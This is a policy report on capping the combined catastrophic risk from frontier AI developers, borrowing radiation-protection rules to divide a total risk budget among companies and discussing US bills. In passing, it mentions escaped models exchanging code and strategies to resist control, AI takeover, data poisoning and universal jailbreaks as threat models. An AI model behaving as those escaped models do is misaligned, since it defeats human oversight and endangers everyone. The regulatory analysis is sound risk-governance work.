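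*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which of a company's uses of computation count as improving AI capabilities, so that governments or companies could limit that computation. A regulator could calculate the amount for each company and add up the total for the industry. But the amount of computation is only weakly linked to harm, because one company may get a much more dangerous model than another from the same amount.

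### Experts' probabilities of catastrophe

Some researchers and forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe directly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

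AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Individual estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the probability of such an outcome below 0.01%, and Yudkowsky has put it above 95%. All these figures predate the most capable current models.

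Expert risk estimates have the clearest link to harm of any measure here, because they are probabilities of the event a cap would limit. But they describe AI as a whole, so a regulator can't use them to determine how much risk one company adds. To estimate that, an expert would have to judge the company's models and safeguards, and much of that information is secret.

### How rough a unit can be

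Effective dose is a rough unit too, and its link to harm is disputed, but everyone calculates it the same way. If the estimated risk per sievert is wrong, it is wrong by the same factor for every source, so a plant that gives a neighbour 0.2 mSv still adds twice the risk of one that gives 0.1 mSv. A regulator can therefore divide a cap fairly between the two plants without knowing the exact risk from either.

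The same approach could help with AI. A regulator could prescribe the tests, how much computation they may use, and how much harm to assume from each successful attack. Developers would then argue about these conventions once instead of at every check. Anterola and colleagues want a common measurement procedure of this kind, which outsiders could audit.

But many errors in AI risk estimates would affect one developer and not another. Suppose two developers each report a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, but one has overestimated its safeguards so badly that its true figure is 1 in 10,000. The regulator would treat both the same, although one was ten times as dangerous. A convention about the harm per attack would not reveal that difference.

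How much error a regulator can tolerate depends on how close the estimate is to the bound. The cyberattack estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten, but even its low end was nearly 14 times the $1 billion reference, so the uncertainty did not change the conclusion about public access. Estimates of extinction risk, however, fall on both sides of a plausible total cap of 1 in 10,000 a year. Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the median superforecaster's figure comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year and the median AI expert's to about 1 in 2,600. A regulator who accepted the superforecasters' figure would have half the cap unused and could admit more developers, while one who accepted the AI experts' figure would have to cut the existing risk by about three quarters.

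## Adding up the risks from several AI developers

The ICRP presumes that one source dominates a person's dose, and this is often true because nuclear sites are mostly far apart. But a global AI catastrophe would reach people wherever they lived, so everyone is exposed to the full risk from every developer.

One developer might still account for most of the total risk, but distance would not be the cause, and a bound on each developer makes this less likely. Once the most dangerous developer has reduced its risk to the bound, any other developer at the bound is just as dangerous. A government therefore has to add up the risks.

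### The formula and its bounds

Let p₁, p₂, …, p_N be the probabilities that each of N developers causes a catastrophe in a given year. If the developers' failures are independent, the probability that none of them causes one is the product of the terms (1 − p), so

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

If the total risk from five developers were capped at 1 in 1,000 a year (a round figure for illustration), the usual radiation ratio of 0.3 mSv per source to a limit of 1 mSv would allow each developer a risk of 3 in 10,000. If all five used their full allowance, the total would be about 1.5 in 1,000, which is 50% above the cap even though every developer had complied.

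A regulator doesn't need independence to set safe shares. However the failures depend on each other,

largest single p ≤ total ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

The total can't be lower than the largest p, because a catastrophe caused by that developer is enough. It can't be higher than the sum, because the sum counts every year with a catastrophe at least once, and counts it twice if two developers each cause one. So if the shares add up to no more than the cap, and every developer keeps to its share, the combined risk from these failures stays within the cap. Five shares of 2 in 10,000, which add up to 10 in 10,000, pass this test. If the failures are independent, the total is 9.996 in 10,000, so at such low levels the sum is hardly stricter than the exact formula.

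At high levels the sum becomes useless, because it can exceed 100%. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a different quantity, cumulative hazard, which adds up exactly when risks are independent:

hazard = −ln(1 − probability)

In Gan's main example, three identical AI companies together have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe during a period of very fast progress. This corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, or 0.46 per company, which gives each company alone a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding 37% three times gives an impossible 111%, but adding the hazards gives the correct total. When probabilities are small, they nearly equal the hazards, so a regulator with a low cap can add the probabilities instead.

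The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is the published proposal closest to a source share, but its numbers are much higher. It suggests that independent assessors estimate the risk from each AI company and that the government hold each company below a maximum. Its worked example accepts a 40% total risk of an irreversible AI takeover, divides it among three companies, and arrives at roughly 1% per month. The group concedes that this is enormously high but doubts that companies could easily do better during such rapid change.

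The example works if the dangerous period lasts 18 months, the group's figure for development at full speed. Three companies at 1% a month for 18 months have a combined risk of 42%. With a fourth company, it would be about 52%. Regulation would probably also lengthen the period, and over 30 months the combined risk from three companies would reach 60%. A monthly bound on each company therefore keeps the total under 40% only if somebody also controls the number of companies and the length of the period.

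### Failures with a shared cause

AI developers use similar methods, so one flaw could affect all of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, gives several examples. Attackers might poison data that every developer trains on, or find a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that works on every model. They might also exploit a weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that many agents use to connect to other software.

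The sum of the developers' individual risks is still an upper bound on the total risk when their failures share a cause. Suppose all five developers rely on the same monitoring method, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of failing everywhere and letting a catastrophe happen. Each developer also has a separate 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe in some other way. Every p is then about 2 in 10,000, and the sum is 10 in 10,000. The true total is about 6 in 10,000, because the sum counts the shared failure five times. A rule that limits the sum therefore keeps the total risk under the cap, but it requires developers to be more careful than they need to be to meet the cap.

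The more serious danger is that every developer makes the same mistake in its estimate. If all five assume that the monitoring method works, each reports 1 in 10,000, and the regulator sees a total of 5 in 10,000, half the cap. If the true chance of the shared failure were 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 15 in 10,000. Nuclear analysts can also overlook a fault, but here one oversight would distort every developer's estimate. A regulator could reduce the problem by assessing widely used methods itself and counting each shared failure once for the whole industry. This would also remove the repeated counting in the monitoring example, giving the correct total of 6 in 10,000 instead of 10.

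### Catastrophes that no single developer causes

Some catastrophes might happen only if systems from two or more developers are involved. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes escaped models that exchange code and strategies and become harder to control. It also notes that a criminal could combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes cascading and simultaneous failures of several models in its definition of intolerable risk.

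If each p covers only what one developer's systems could do alone, the sum leaves these events out. Let q be the yearly probability of a catastrophe that arises from interaction between developers' systems. Then

total ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N + q

The government has to reserve part of the cap for q. With a cap of 10 in 10,000 and a reserve of 2 in 10,000, five developers with equal shares would each get 1.6 in 10,000.

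*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for finding such interactions among a single developer's systems. The developer divides everything it wants to deploy, which may include millions of copies of a model, into smaller subsystems. It first argues that no subsystem is likely to cause a catastrophe by itself, then looks for ways in which several could cause one together. The paper uses 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk for one developer's whole deployment, which would be the entire cap in the example here. Applying the second step across the industry would require someone with access to every developer's systems. Banerjee and Raju's risk budget also covers only one system, and they say it might need extra terms for interactions among several.

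The government could avoid the reserve by counting each interaction in the p of every developer involved. The sum would then cover interactions, though it would count one between two developers twice. But each developer would have to forecast how its models would behave alongside rivals' models, which it cannot inspect. A regulator is in a better position to make that forecast, though still a poor one.

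The reserve might also have to grow faster than the number of developers, because five developers form 10 pairs and ten form 45. If each pair added a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, q would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 4.5 in 10,000, nearly half the cap, without counting any risk from groups of three. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured q for even one pair.

Other combined harms don't fit the formula. Raman and colleagues think the most probable insidious harms, such as widespread discrimination or job losses, will come from the cumulative effect of many AI systems in critical fields. Such harm may build up over years without any single event that an analyst could assign a probability to.

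### Racing

A developer's conduct can also change how dangerous its competitors are. In Gan's model, each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI models more capable. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win the market but has less time to learn how to make its AI models safe. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them, but each company considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

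Gan sets the model up so that three racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's example. Under a common rule that maximised the companies' joint value, they would spend only 0.06% on capability research and finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

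Another company can increase the combined risk even if it adds no danger of its own. Gan compares industries of different sizes, assuming that an industry's danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many companies it contains. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five, entirely because the companies race harder. If a regulator had assessed the first two companies before the third arrived, its estimates for both would then be too low.

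One company's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the 0.06% level, the other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. In the model, a small act of restraint even makes rivals speed up if the prize for leading the market is less than N(N − 2) times the value that each surviving company keeps anyway. The threshold is 3 times that value for three companies and 15 times for five, so for a given prize, rivals are more likely to speed up in a larger industry.

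Companies also cancel out some of the benefit of better safety research by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept their original pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the racing companies would speed up, it would fall only to 66%.

These figures depend on inputs that Gan calls illustrative. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also leaves out revenue from customers and has each company choose one research share for the whole period, whereas real companies would watch their rivals and adjust. The model is better evidence that one developer's risk depends on its competitors than it is for the size of that effect.

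The sum remains a valid upper bound as long as each p reflects what the competitors are currently doing, but the figures go out of date. Suppose five developers each have a risk of 2 in 10,000, so their total equals the cap of 10 in 10,000. One of them releases an impressive model, the others cut their testing to catch up, and every developer's risk rises by a quarter before the next assessment. The total is then 12.5 in 10,000. To allow for such a rise, the shares should add up to no more than 80% of the cap. If the government also reserves 2 in 10,000 for interactions, each of the five shares falls to about 1.3 in 10,000, less than half of what the radiation ratio would allow.

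If the government enforced the shares well, this reserve could be smaller than Gan's results for unregulated companies suggest, because a developer that had used its full share could speed up only if it found a way to do so without adding risk. But some effects on competitors would continue. The AI Futures Project notes that rivals may steal a company's model or train their own models on its output, and that such effects are hard to capture in assessments of the company's near-term risk.

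### Marginal risk

A developer might object that its share should reflect only its marginal risk. If failures are independent, and the other developers would behave the same way without it, subtracting the total without developer i from the total with it gives

marginal risk of i = p_i × product of (1 − p_j) over all the other developers

This is the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe and nobody else does. When the others are very dangerous, the product is small, and so is the marginal risk.

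The AI researcher David Krueger rejects the idea of marginal risk in a post called *marginal risk is bs*. He draws an analogy to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. The existence of another equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. He also argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one should be at least about a tenth of the total, which would still be unacceptable if the total is a high risk of human extinction.

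A commenter replied with an example in which the marginal risk is much smaller than that. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, compared with 96% if there are only two developers. The commenter assumed that each such AI has a 90% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would kill everyone, and that the first one built decides the outcome. The chance of extinction is then 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two. Krueger agreed that his calculation had been too simple, and said it was more accurate for smaller risks.

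The following table shows how much the size of the risk matters for three equally dangerous developers with independent failures.

| Each developer's own risk | Total risk | Marginal risk of each | Sum of the three marginal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2997% | 0.0998% | 0.2994% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1% | 24.3% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2% | 9.6% |

In the last row, each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk. If a regulator asked each of them to justify only that much, nobody would have to answer for about 90 of the 99 points. In the first row, a developer's marginal risk is almost the same as its own risk, so it can hardly use its competitors' risk as an excuse. If failures are independent, the argument that one more developer makes little difference holds only when the total risk is far above anything a government should accept.

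Shared causes can make marginal risk misleading even when risks are low. If one flaw would make all five developers fail together, and nothing else could go wrong, removing any one developer would not change the total risk, so each would have a marginal risk of zero, however high that total is. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Every mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable. Adding up the developers' own risks likewise holds each one responsible, because each p counts in full.

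Krueger also objects that a developer can make its marginal risk look small by advancing in smaller steps. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10%, though each increase looks minor. Giving each developer a share of a total cap makes this harder to exploit, because the share limits the developer's overall risk rather than the increase from its latest step.

### Developers that make others safer

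Another commenter on Krueger's post replied that people who work on advanced AI justify their work by the belief that it improves the chance of a good future, not by the claim that it adds little risk. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing unilaterally.

This argument can be correct, and a simple sum does not reveal when it is. If a developer's presence lowers its competitors' risks, then for small probabilities

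net effect ≈ the developer's own p − the total reduction in the others' p

If four developers each pose a risk of 3 in 10,000, the total is 12 in 10,000. If a fifth enters with a risk of 1 in 10,000 and publishes safety research that lowers each of the others to 2.5 in 10,000, the total falls to 11 in 10,000. That total is correct, but the newcomer's share of it is 1 in 10,000, which doesn't reflect the 2 in 10,000 its research removed from the other four. A regulator that shut the newcomer down to eliminate its share might bring the total back to 12 in 10,000.

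The effect can be large when the competitors are reckless. In the commenter's example with three developers, suppose one has a 50% chance of building a misaligned AI instead of 90%. The chance of extinction is about 76% with all three developers and 86.4% if the safer one drops out, so including it lowers the total by about 10 points even though it is very dangerous itself. This result depends entirely on the assumption that whoever succeeds first can stop everyone else, which is much less plausible if several companies reach dangerous capabilities within a few months of each other.

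The same formula also works against the argument, because a new developer may make its competitors race harder. In Gan's model, the third company raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75% entirely through its effect on the pace of the industry. To decide which effect is larger, a regulator would have to know what the other companies would have done without the new developer, and most people with relevant information work for companies with a stake in the answer. Even if a new developer lowers the total risk, the total may still exceed the cap, as in the example with five developers, where the newcomer reduces it only to 11 in 10,000.

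## Dividing a total cap among AI developers and enforcing it

To cap the combined risk from AI, a government has to decide how much of that risk each developer may create. The scheme described here is this report's own, based on the radiation rules, and the cited works argue for only parts of it.

The government would first choose the cap and the event it covers. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill to regulate the most capable models, covers single incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A cap of 1 in 1,000 a year would be strict for such incidents, because one large cyberattack could do that much damage. The same cap would be lax for human extinction, because it would allow everyone a yearly risk of death ten times the highest that HSE thought the public should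 tolerate from a large industrial plant. The examples below apply a cap of 1 in 1,000 a year to a disaster that kills a million people.

Campos and colleagues say this figure should be set through a democratically legitimate process. They point out that each company now sets its own tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses, and that most outsiders cannot tell what that tolerance is.

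### What counts as one source

A source could be a deployment, a model or a whole company.

Deployments are the easiest unit to split. Suppose each one is allowed a yearly risk of 0.2 in 10,000. A company with three deployments, a chat service, a programming agent and a copy hosted by another firm, is then allowed 0.6 in 10,000. If it sells the agent as six products for six industries, its allowance rises to 1.6 in 10,000, although the agent has not changed.

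Counting models prevents this, but a developer could train several specialised models instead of one general one, or try to divide a single model's training into stages. The *FRONTIER Act* partly addresses this by adding the computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. Counting by model can also lump together very different uses. A filtered chat service and an unsupervised agent with access to a bank's computers may run on the same model, and an average over both would hide the danger of the agent.

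The company is the best of the three units because its managers control all its models and safeguards. The ICRP likewise links the definition of a source to the choice of protective measures. A company's total should include models it uses only internally, since those could also escape, and versions that customers have fine-tuned on its servers. The company could then divide its share among its deployments, as HSE's assessors did with the fault sequences in a reactor.

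A company could also increase its share by splitting. If five companies have equal shares of 1.8 in 10,000 and one divides into two, each of the six resulting companies gets 1.5 in 10,000, so the two halves hold 3.0 in 10,000 between them. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates, meaning businesses under common control. A similar rule for shares would cover subsidiaries, but not a new company that former employees founded and the old company partly financed without controlling it. If two of the original five companies merged instead, their combined share would fall from 3.6 in 10,000 to 2.25 in 10,000, which could deter a careful company from taking over a careless one.

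### Rules for dividing the cap

A cap of 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000, leaves 9 in 10,000 to divide after a tenth is held in reserve. Five is a realistic number of developers, since *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, puts roughly five companies in its top tier.

The table compares equal shares with shares based on past activity, measured here by the computation each company has used. All the numbers are invented, and the shares are yearly probabilities in units of 1 in 10,000.

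| Developer | Part of past computation | Equal shares, five developers | Shares by past activity | Equal shares after F enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 30% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| C | 15% | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| D | 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| E | 5% | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| F | none | none | none | 1.5 |

Equal shares are simple, and no company can increase its share by growing. The largest company loses the most, and its customers lose any services it has to withdraw. Every existing company's share also shrinks when another company enters. Because everyone is exposed to every developer, the existing companies would each have to cut their risk by a sixth to make room for F. If F started before they did, the shares in use would total 10.5 in 10,000, which exceeds the cap even before counting the reserve.

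The existing companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against new competitors. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, argues that any credible system for vetting models must be "pro-competitive", which is hard to reconcile with a fixed total. A government could reduce the conflict by planning for six companies from the start and leaving the sixth share unassigned. Each of the first five would give up 0.3 but would know its allowance in advance.

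Dividing the cap by past activity avoids a sudden withdrawal of products that people rely on, but it rewards the companies that moved fastest. If the industry expected such a rule, each company would have a reason to expand before the counting date. E gets a quarter of what it would under equal shares, and F cannot enter unless another company gives up part of its share.

A government could also allocate risk by benefit, much as the American caps on krypton allow releases in proportion to the electricity produced. But AI has no unit of benefit comparable to the kilowatt-hour, which is the same whoever generates it. Revenue is easy to measure, but allocating by revenue would treat a dollar from advertising the same as a dollar from medical research, give no credit for free services, and disadvantage companies whose work pays off slowly. The government would also have to divide a fixed total,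 because allowances that grew with the industry's output would not limit the total risk.

If the government auctioned shares of the cap, it would not have to judge companies' merits. It could spend the proceeds on defences such as disease surveillance, which would give the public something in return for bearing the risk. But a company could bid high because it expects large profits, even if it would do little good, and a smaller developer with better safety research might be outbid.

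Companies could also trade their shares of the cap. Suppose A could cut its risk by 0.5 in 10,000 for $50 million, while E would have to give up a product worth $200 million to make the same cut. If E pays A $100 million for that part of A's share, both gain and the total stays the same. Trading suits AI better than radiation in one respect, because a global catastrophe threatens the same people whichever company causes it. If two power stations traded dose allowances, the buyer's neighbours would receive more radiation.

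With trading, a company could sell risk allowance it does not have. Suppose all five developers pose a risk of 1.8 in 10,000, but A mistakenly estimates its own risk at 1.0. A sells the 0.8 difference to E, which increases its risk by that amount. The official total is still within 9 in 10,000, but the true total is 9.8, and a second mistake of the same size would take it over the cap. With estimates as poor as today's, the companies that underestimated their risk most would have the most to sell. Equal shares without trading would be a safer way to begin, though more expensive for the industry.

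### Justification before a share, reduction below it

The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains a test much like the ICRP's principle of justification. The government would license independent verification organisations to assess whether each of the largest developers reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

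That test could not replace a cap. Suppose a model brings benefits of $100 billion a year, and the regulator values each death avoided at $10 million, as the NRC's price for radiation dose implies. The model would pass with up to 10,000 expected deaths a year, which is equivalent to a 1% yearly chance of killing a million people and is ten times the whole cap. Everyone would bear the risk, while much of the benefit would go to customers and shareholders. The two-tier design would therefore require a developer to pass the test and also stay within its share of the cap.

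The developer would still have to reduce its risk below its share where it reasonably could. At the same value per death, a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 100,000 avoids ten expected deaths a year, which is worth $100 million. If the safeguard costs $30 million, the developer should adopt it, even if its risk is already within its share. The unused part of the share should not automatically go to other companies, or the total would never fall.

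### An exemption level for small deployments

A regulator could not assess every small company that runs a language model, so it would need to exempt some. In radiation protection, the usual exemption level is 1% of the public limit. 1% of the AI cap would be 1 in 100,000 a year, and a hundred exempt companies at that level would use up the whole cap. The regulator could instead set aside half of the reserve, or 0.5 in 10,000, for all exempt companies combined, and keep the rest for catastrophes that arise from interactions between developers. If there were 500 exempt companies, each could pose a risk of at most 1 in 10 million a year. The exemption should depend on a company's total risk, because otherwise a large developer could exempt its deployments one by one.

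Nobody can measure a risk of 1 in 10 million, so the regulator would need a proxy. The *FRONTIER Act* covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and places heavier duties on larger developers, based on their revenue and AI development spending for the previous three years. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also have a licensed organisation verify its risk management.

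These tiers have two weaknesses as an exemption rule. First, independent verification is required only of companies that meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model for its own research but sold very little would escape it. Second, the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. An AI regulator would need to be able to lower its thresholds, because models below them will become more dangerous as training methods improve and developers can build the same capability with less computation.

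### Open weights as an existing situation

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run a copy. Anterola and colleagues explain that people can then fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and build it into autonomous tools, so the risk may be greater than when the public uses it through the developer's servers.

Releasing a model's weights is still a planned exposure before publication, because the developer can decide against it. The FRONTIER Act gives such a release as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. But nobody can reverse a release, so counting only one year of its risk would be too lenient. The ICRP counts all the future dose from inhaled plutonium in the year a worker inhales it, and a regulator could treat a release in the same way. If an open model would add a risk of 0.2 in 10,000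 a year for five years, until defences caught up, the regulator would count the full 1.0 in 10,000 against the developer's share in the year of release. That leaves 0.8 of an equal share for the developer's other activities. A developer that released one such model every year would reach a yearly risk of 1.0 in 10,000 in the fifth year, so this rule is no stricter than it needs to be.

Once the weights are public, the release becomes an existing situation, like radon. The government then has to reduce the harm in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing vulnerable software. It could set a reference level to decide how urgently to act. Stolen weights are also an existing situation once copies are circulating.

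Leaving existing open models out of the official total could make the cap look more protective than it is. If those models posed a risk of 3 in 10,000, the public could face 13 in 10,000 while every developer complied and the official total stayed at 10 in 10,000. The regulator should therefore publish both totals. It should also keep counting the risk from released weights against the developer's limit, or developers could lower their counted risk by releasing weights.

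### Who would keep the total

Someone would have to record every developer's estimate, count shared failures only once, and refuse new activity once the cap was reached. Companies are poorly suited to this because they cannot inspect each other's models and would benefit from low estimates. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups urged Congress to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits (ARI, 2026).

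Congress has three main AI bills to consider. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None appears to require the regulator to add up the risks from different companies, though each would provide some of the means to do so.

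- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A regulator could use this step to check whether the developer had room left in its share. But approval before release would come too late for a model that was already dangerous in internal use.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. They could look for flaws that several developers share. The regulator could also make companies keep to bounds on how fast their models' capabilities grow. These would be the closest thing in the three bills to source shares, although they would limit capability instead of risk.
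- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, would set no binding federal safety standards. Under the July text, each verification organisation would propose its own tests and methods for the government to approve. If two organisations used different methods, the regulator could not safely add their results.

The emergency powers in these bills would not be enough to enforce a total cap. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the July version for letting the Commerce Department intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Five companies that each raised their risk from 1.8 to 2.5 in 10,000 would together exceed the cap, but probably none of them would present an imminent danger. Once the department did intervene, it could issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a model even inside the company that built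 it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

Fines alone might not stop a large developer from exceeding its share of the cap, so the regulator would also need the power to suspend a model or withdraw a share. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day under the bill's transparency and reporting rules. If exceeding a share carried the same fine, a year-long breach would cost up to $365 million, which is less than 1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year.

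The American government already approves some releases informally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request in the summer of 2026, before the administration cleared a wider release in July. Like Britain's decisions on new reactors, these approvals come one at a time, without a running total of the combined risk.

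The regulator would also need far more money. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too small to assess models systematically. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

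States could add their own rules under all three bills. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Such rules are compatible with a total cap, because a state that set a smaller share for a developer would only lower the sum.

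### National caps on a global risk

If two countries each capped their own developers at 1 in 1,000 a year, people in both would face a risk of up to 2 in 1,000. To keep the total to 1 in 1,000, governments would first have to divide a global cap among themselves, and each rule for dividing a cap among companies has a counterpart for countries. Dividing it by population would give the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, 0.4 in 10,000 for all its developers together. That is less than a quarter of what one company receives in the example above, so the US government would be unlikely to agree. Dividing it by past activity would favour the United States and leave most of the world with almost none.

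Without a treaty, a government could subtract foreign risk from its own cap. If foreign developers posed a risk of 4 in 10,000, five domestic companies would share 5 in 10,000 after the reserve, or 1 in 10,000 each. The cap would then cover both foreign and domestic risk, but careless foreign companies could leave careful domestic ones with too little allowance to operate. If foreign risk alone exceeded the cap, the domestic allowance would be zero, even if the domestic companies were helping to reduce the foreign risk. A government might prefer to treat foreign risk like the risk from open weights, publishing it separately and trying to reduce it through diplomacy and defences.

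Regulators of a large market have some influence abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could support a European system of shares, but they give the Commission much less control over a model that a foreign laboratory uses only internally.

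### Why companies should not divide the cap themselves

If the leading developers agreed on shares among themselves without waiting for governments, the agreement would look much like a cartel's production quotas, because a share limits how much a company can build and sell. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had entered an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The claim may fail, but a written table of quotas would be much easier to challenge in court than public statements.

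Antitrust law protects the public because five companies that divided the cap among themselves could leave no room for a sixth and justify this on safety grounds. If a regulator set the shares, each company would be following a public rule instead of making a deal with its rivals. Congress could make this legally clearer by addressing antitrust in the statute. The regulator should also run any trading of shares, so that companies do not have to exchange confidential plans.

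### Whether a share is a licence to impose risk

A critic could object that giving a company a share of the cap gives it a right to impose that much risk. A company with an allowance of 1.8 in 10,000 may feel free to use all of it, and may defend itself after a disaster by saying it had permission.

The duty to reduce risk below the share answers the first part of this objection, but only if the regulator enforces it. If the regulator dropped the duty, as the NRC proposes to do with ALARA, companies would have little reason to stay well below their shares. Auctions and trading make the problem worse, because a company that has paid for a share will expect to use it. The government should therefore grant shares for short periods and not compensate companies if it later reduces them.

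The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a government could keep that liability in place even for companies that stay within their shares of the cap. Liability deters moderate harms, but it is a much weaker deterrent for catastrophes, because a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage and nobody could sue after human extinction.

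The objection still partly holds, because any system that allows frontier AI permits some risk. But having no cap also permits risk, without a stated maximum.

### Consent

The people exposed never agreed to the risk. On one view, therefore, no positive probability of catastrophe is legitimate, however small.

Applied strictly, this principle would let any person veto any hazard. It would prohibit nuclear power and also aircraft, which occasionally crash on people who never chose to fly. Hansson's weaker version, a right that other considerations can override, seems more plausible. Whether they override it depends partly on the size of the risk, and on whether the people exposed benefit from the activity and have a say in it.

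AI does poorly on the last of these. The neighbours of a planned power station can attend an inquiry, and some can move away, but nobody can escape a global catastrophe by moving. Campos and colleagues' democratic process would give voters in the regulating country some control, but the US Congress, for example, does not represent the 96% of the world's population who live elsewhere, and future generations cannot vote. An international body would be more legitimate, though most people would still have only a distant influence on it.

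The risk to each person depends on how many people the disaster would kill. At a cap of 1 in 1,000 a year, a disaster that kills a million people at random gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 8 million, well below the level the ICRP thinks people commonly regard as trivial. A government could reasonably defend that risk if the benefits were large and widely shared, although it would still have to answer for a thousand expected deaths a year. If the disaster were human extinction, each person's risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year, or nearly 7% over 70 years. The ICRP treats 1 in 1,000 a year as about the most that informed workers accept in return for a benefit, and nobody has asked the public to accept it.

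The lack of consent is therefore a strong reason for a much lower cap on extinction risk. If the cap were 1 in 10,000 a year, HSE's maximum for one member of the public, each of five developers would get a share of 1.8 in 100,000 after the reserve. No developer can currently show that its risk is that low, so a regulator that put the burden of proof on developers would have to refuse them all.
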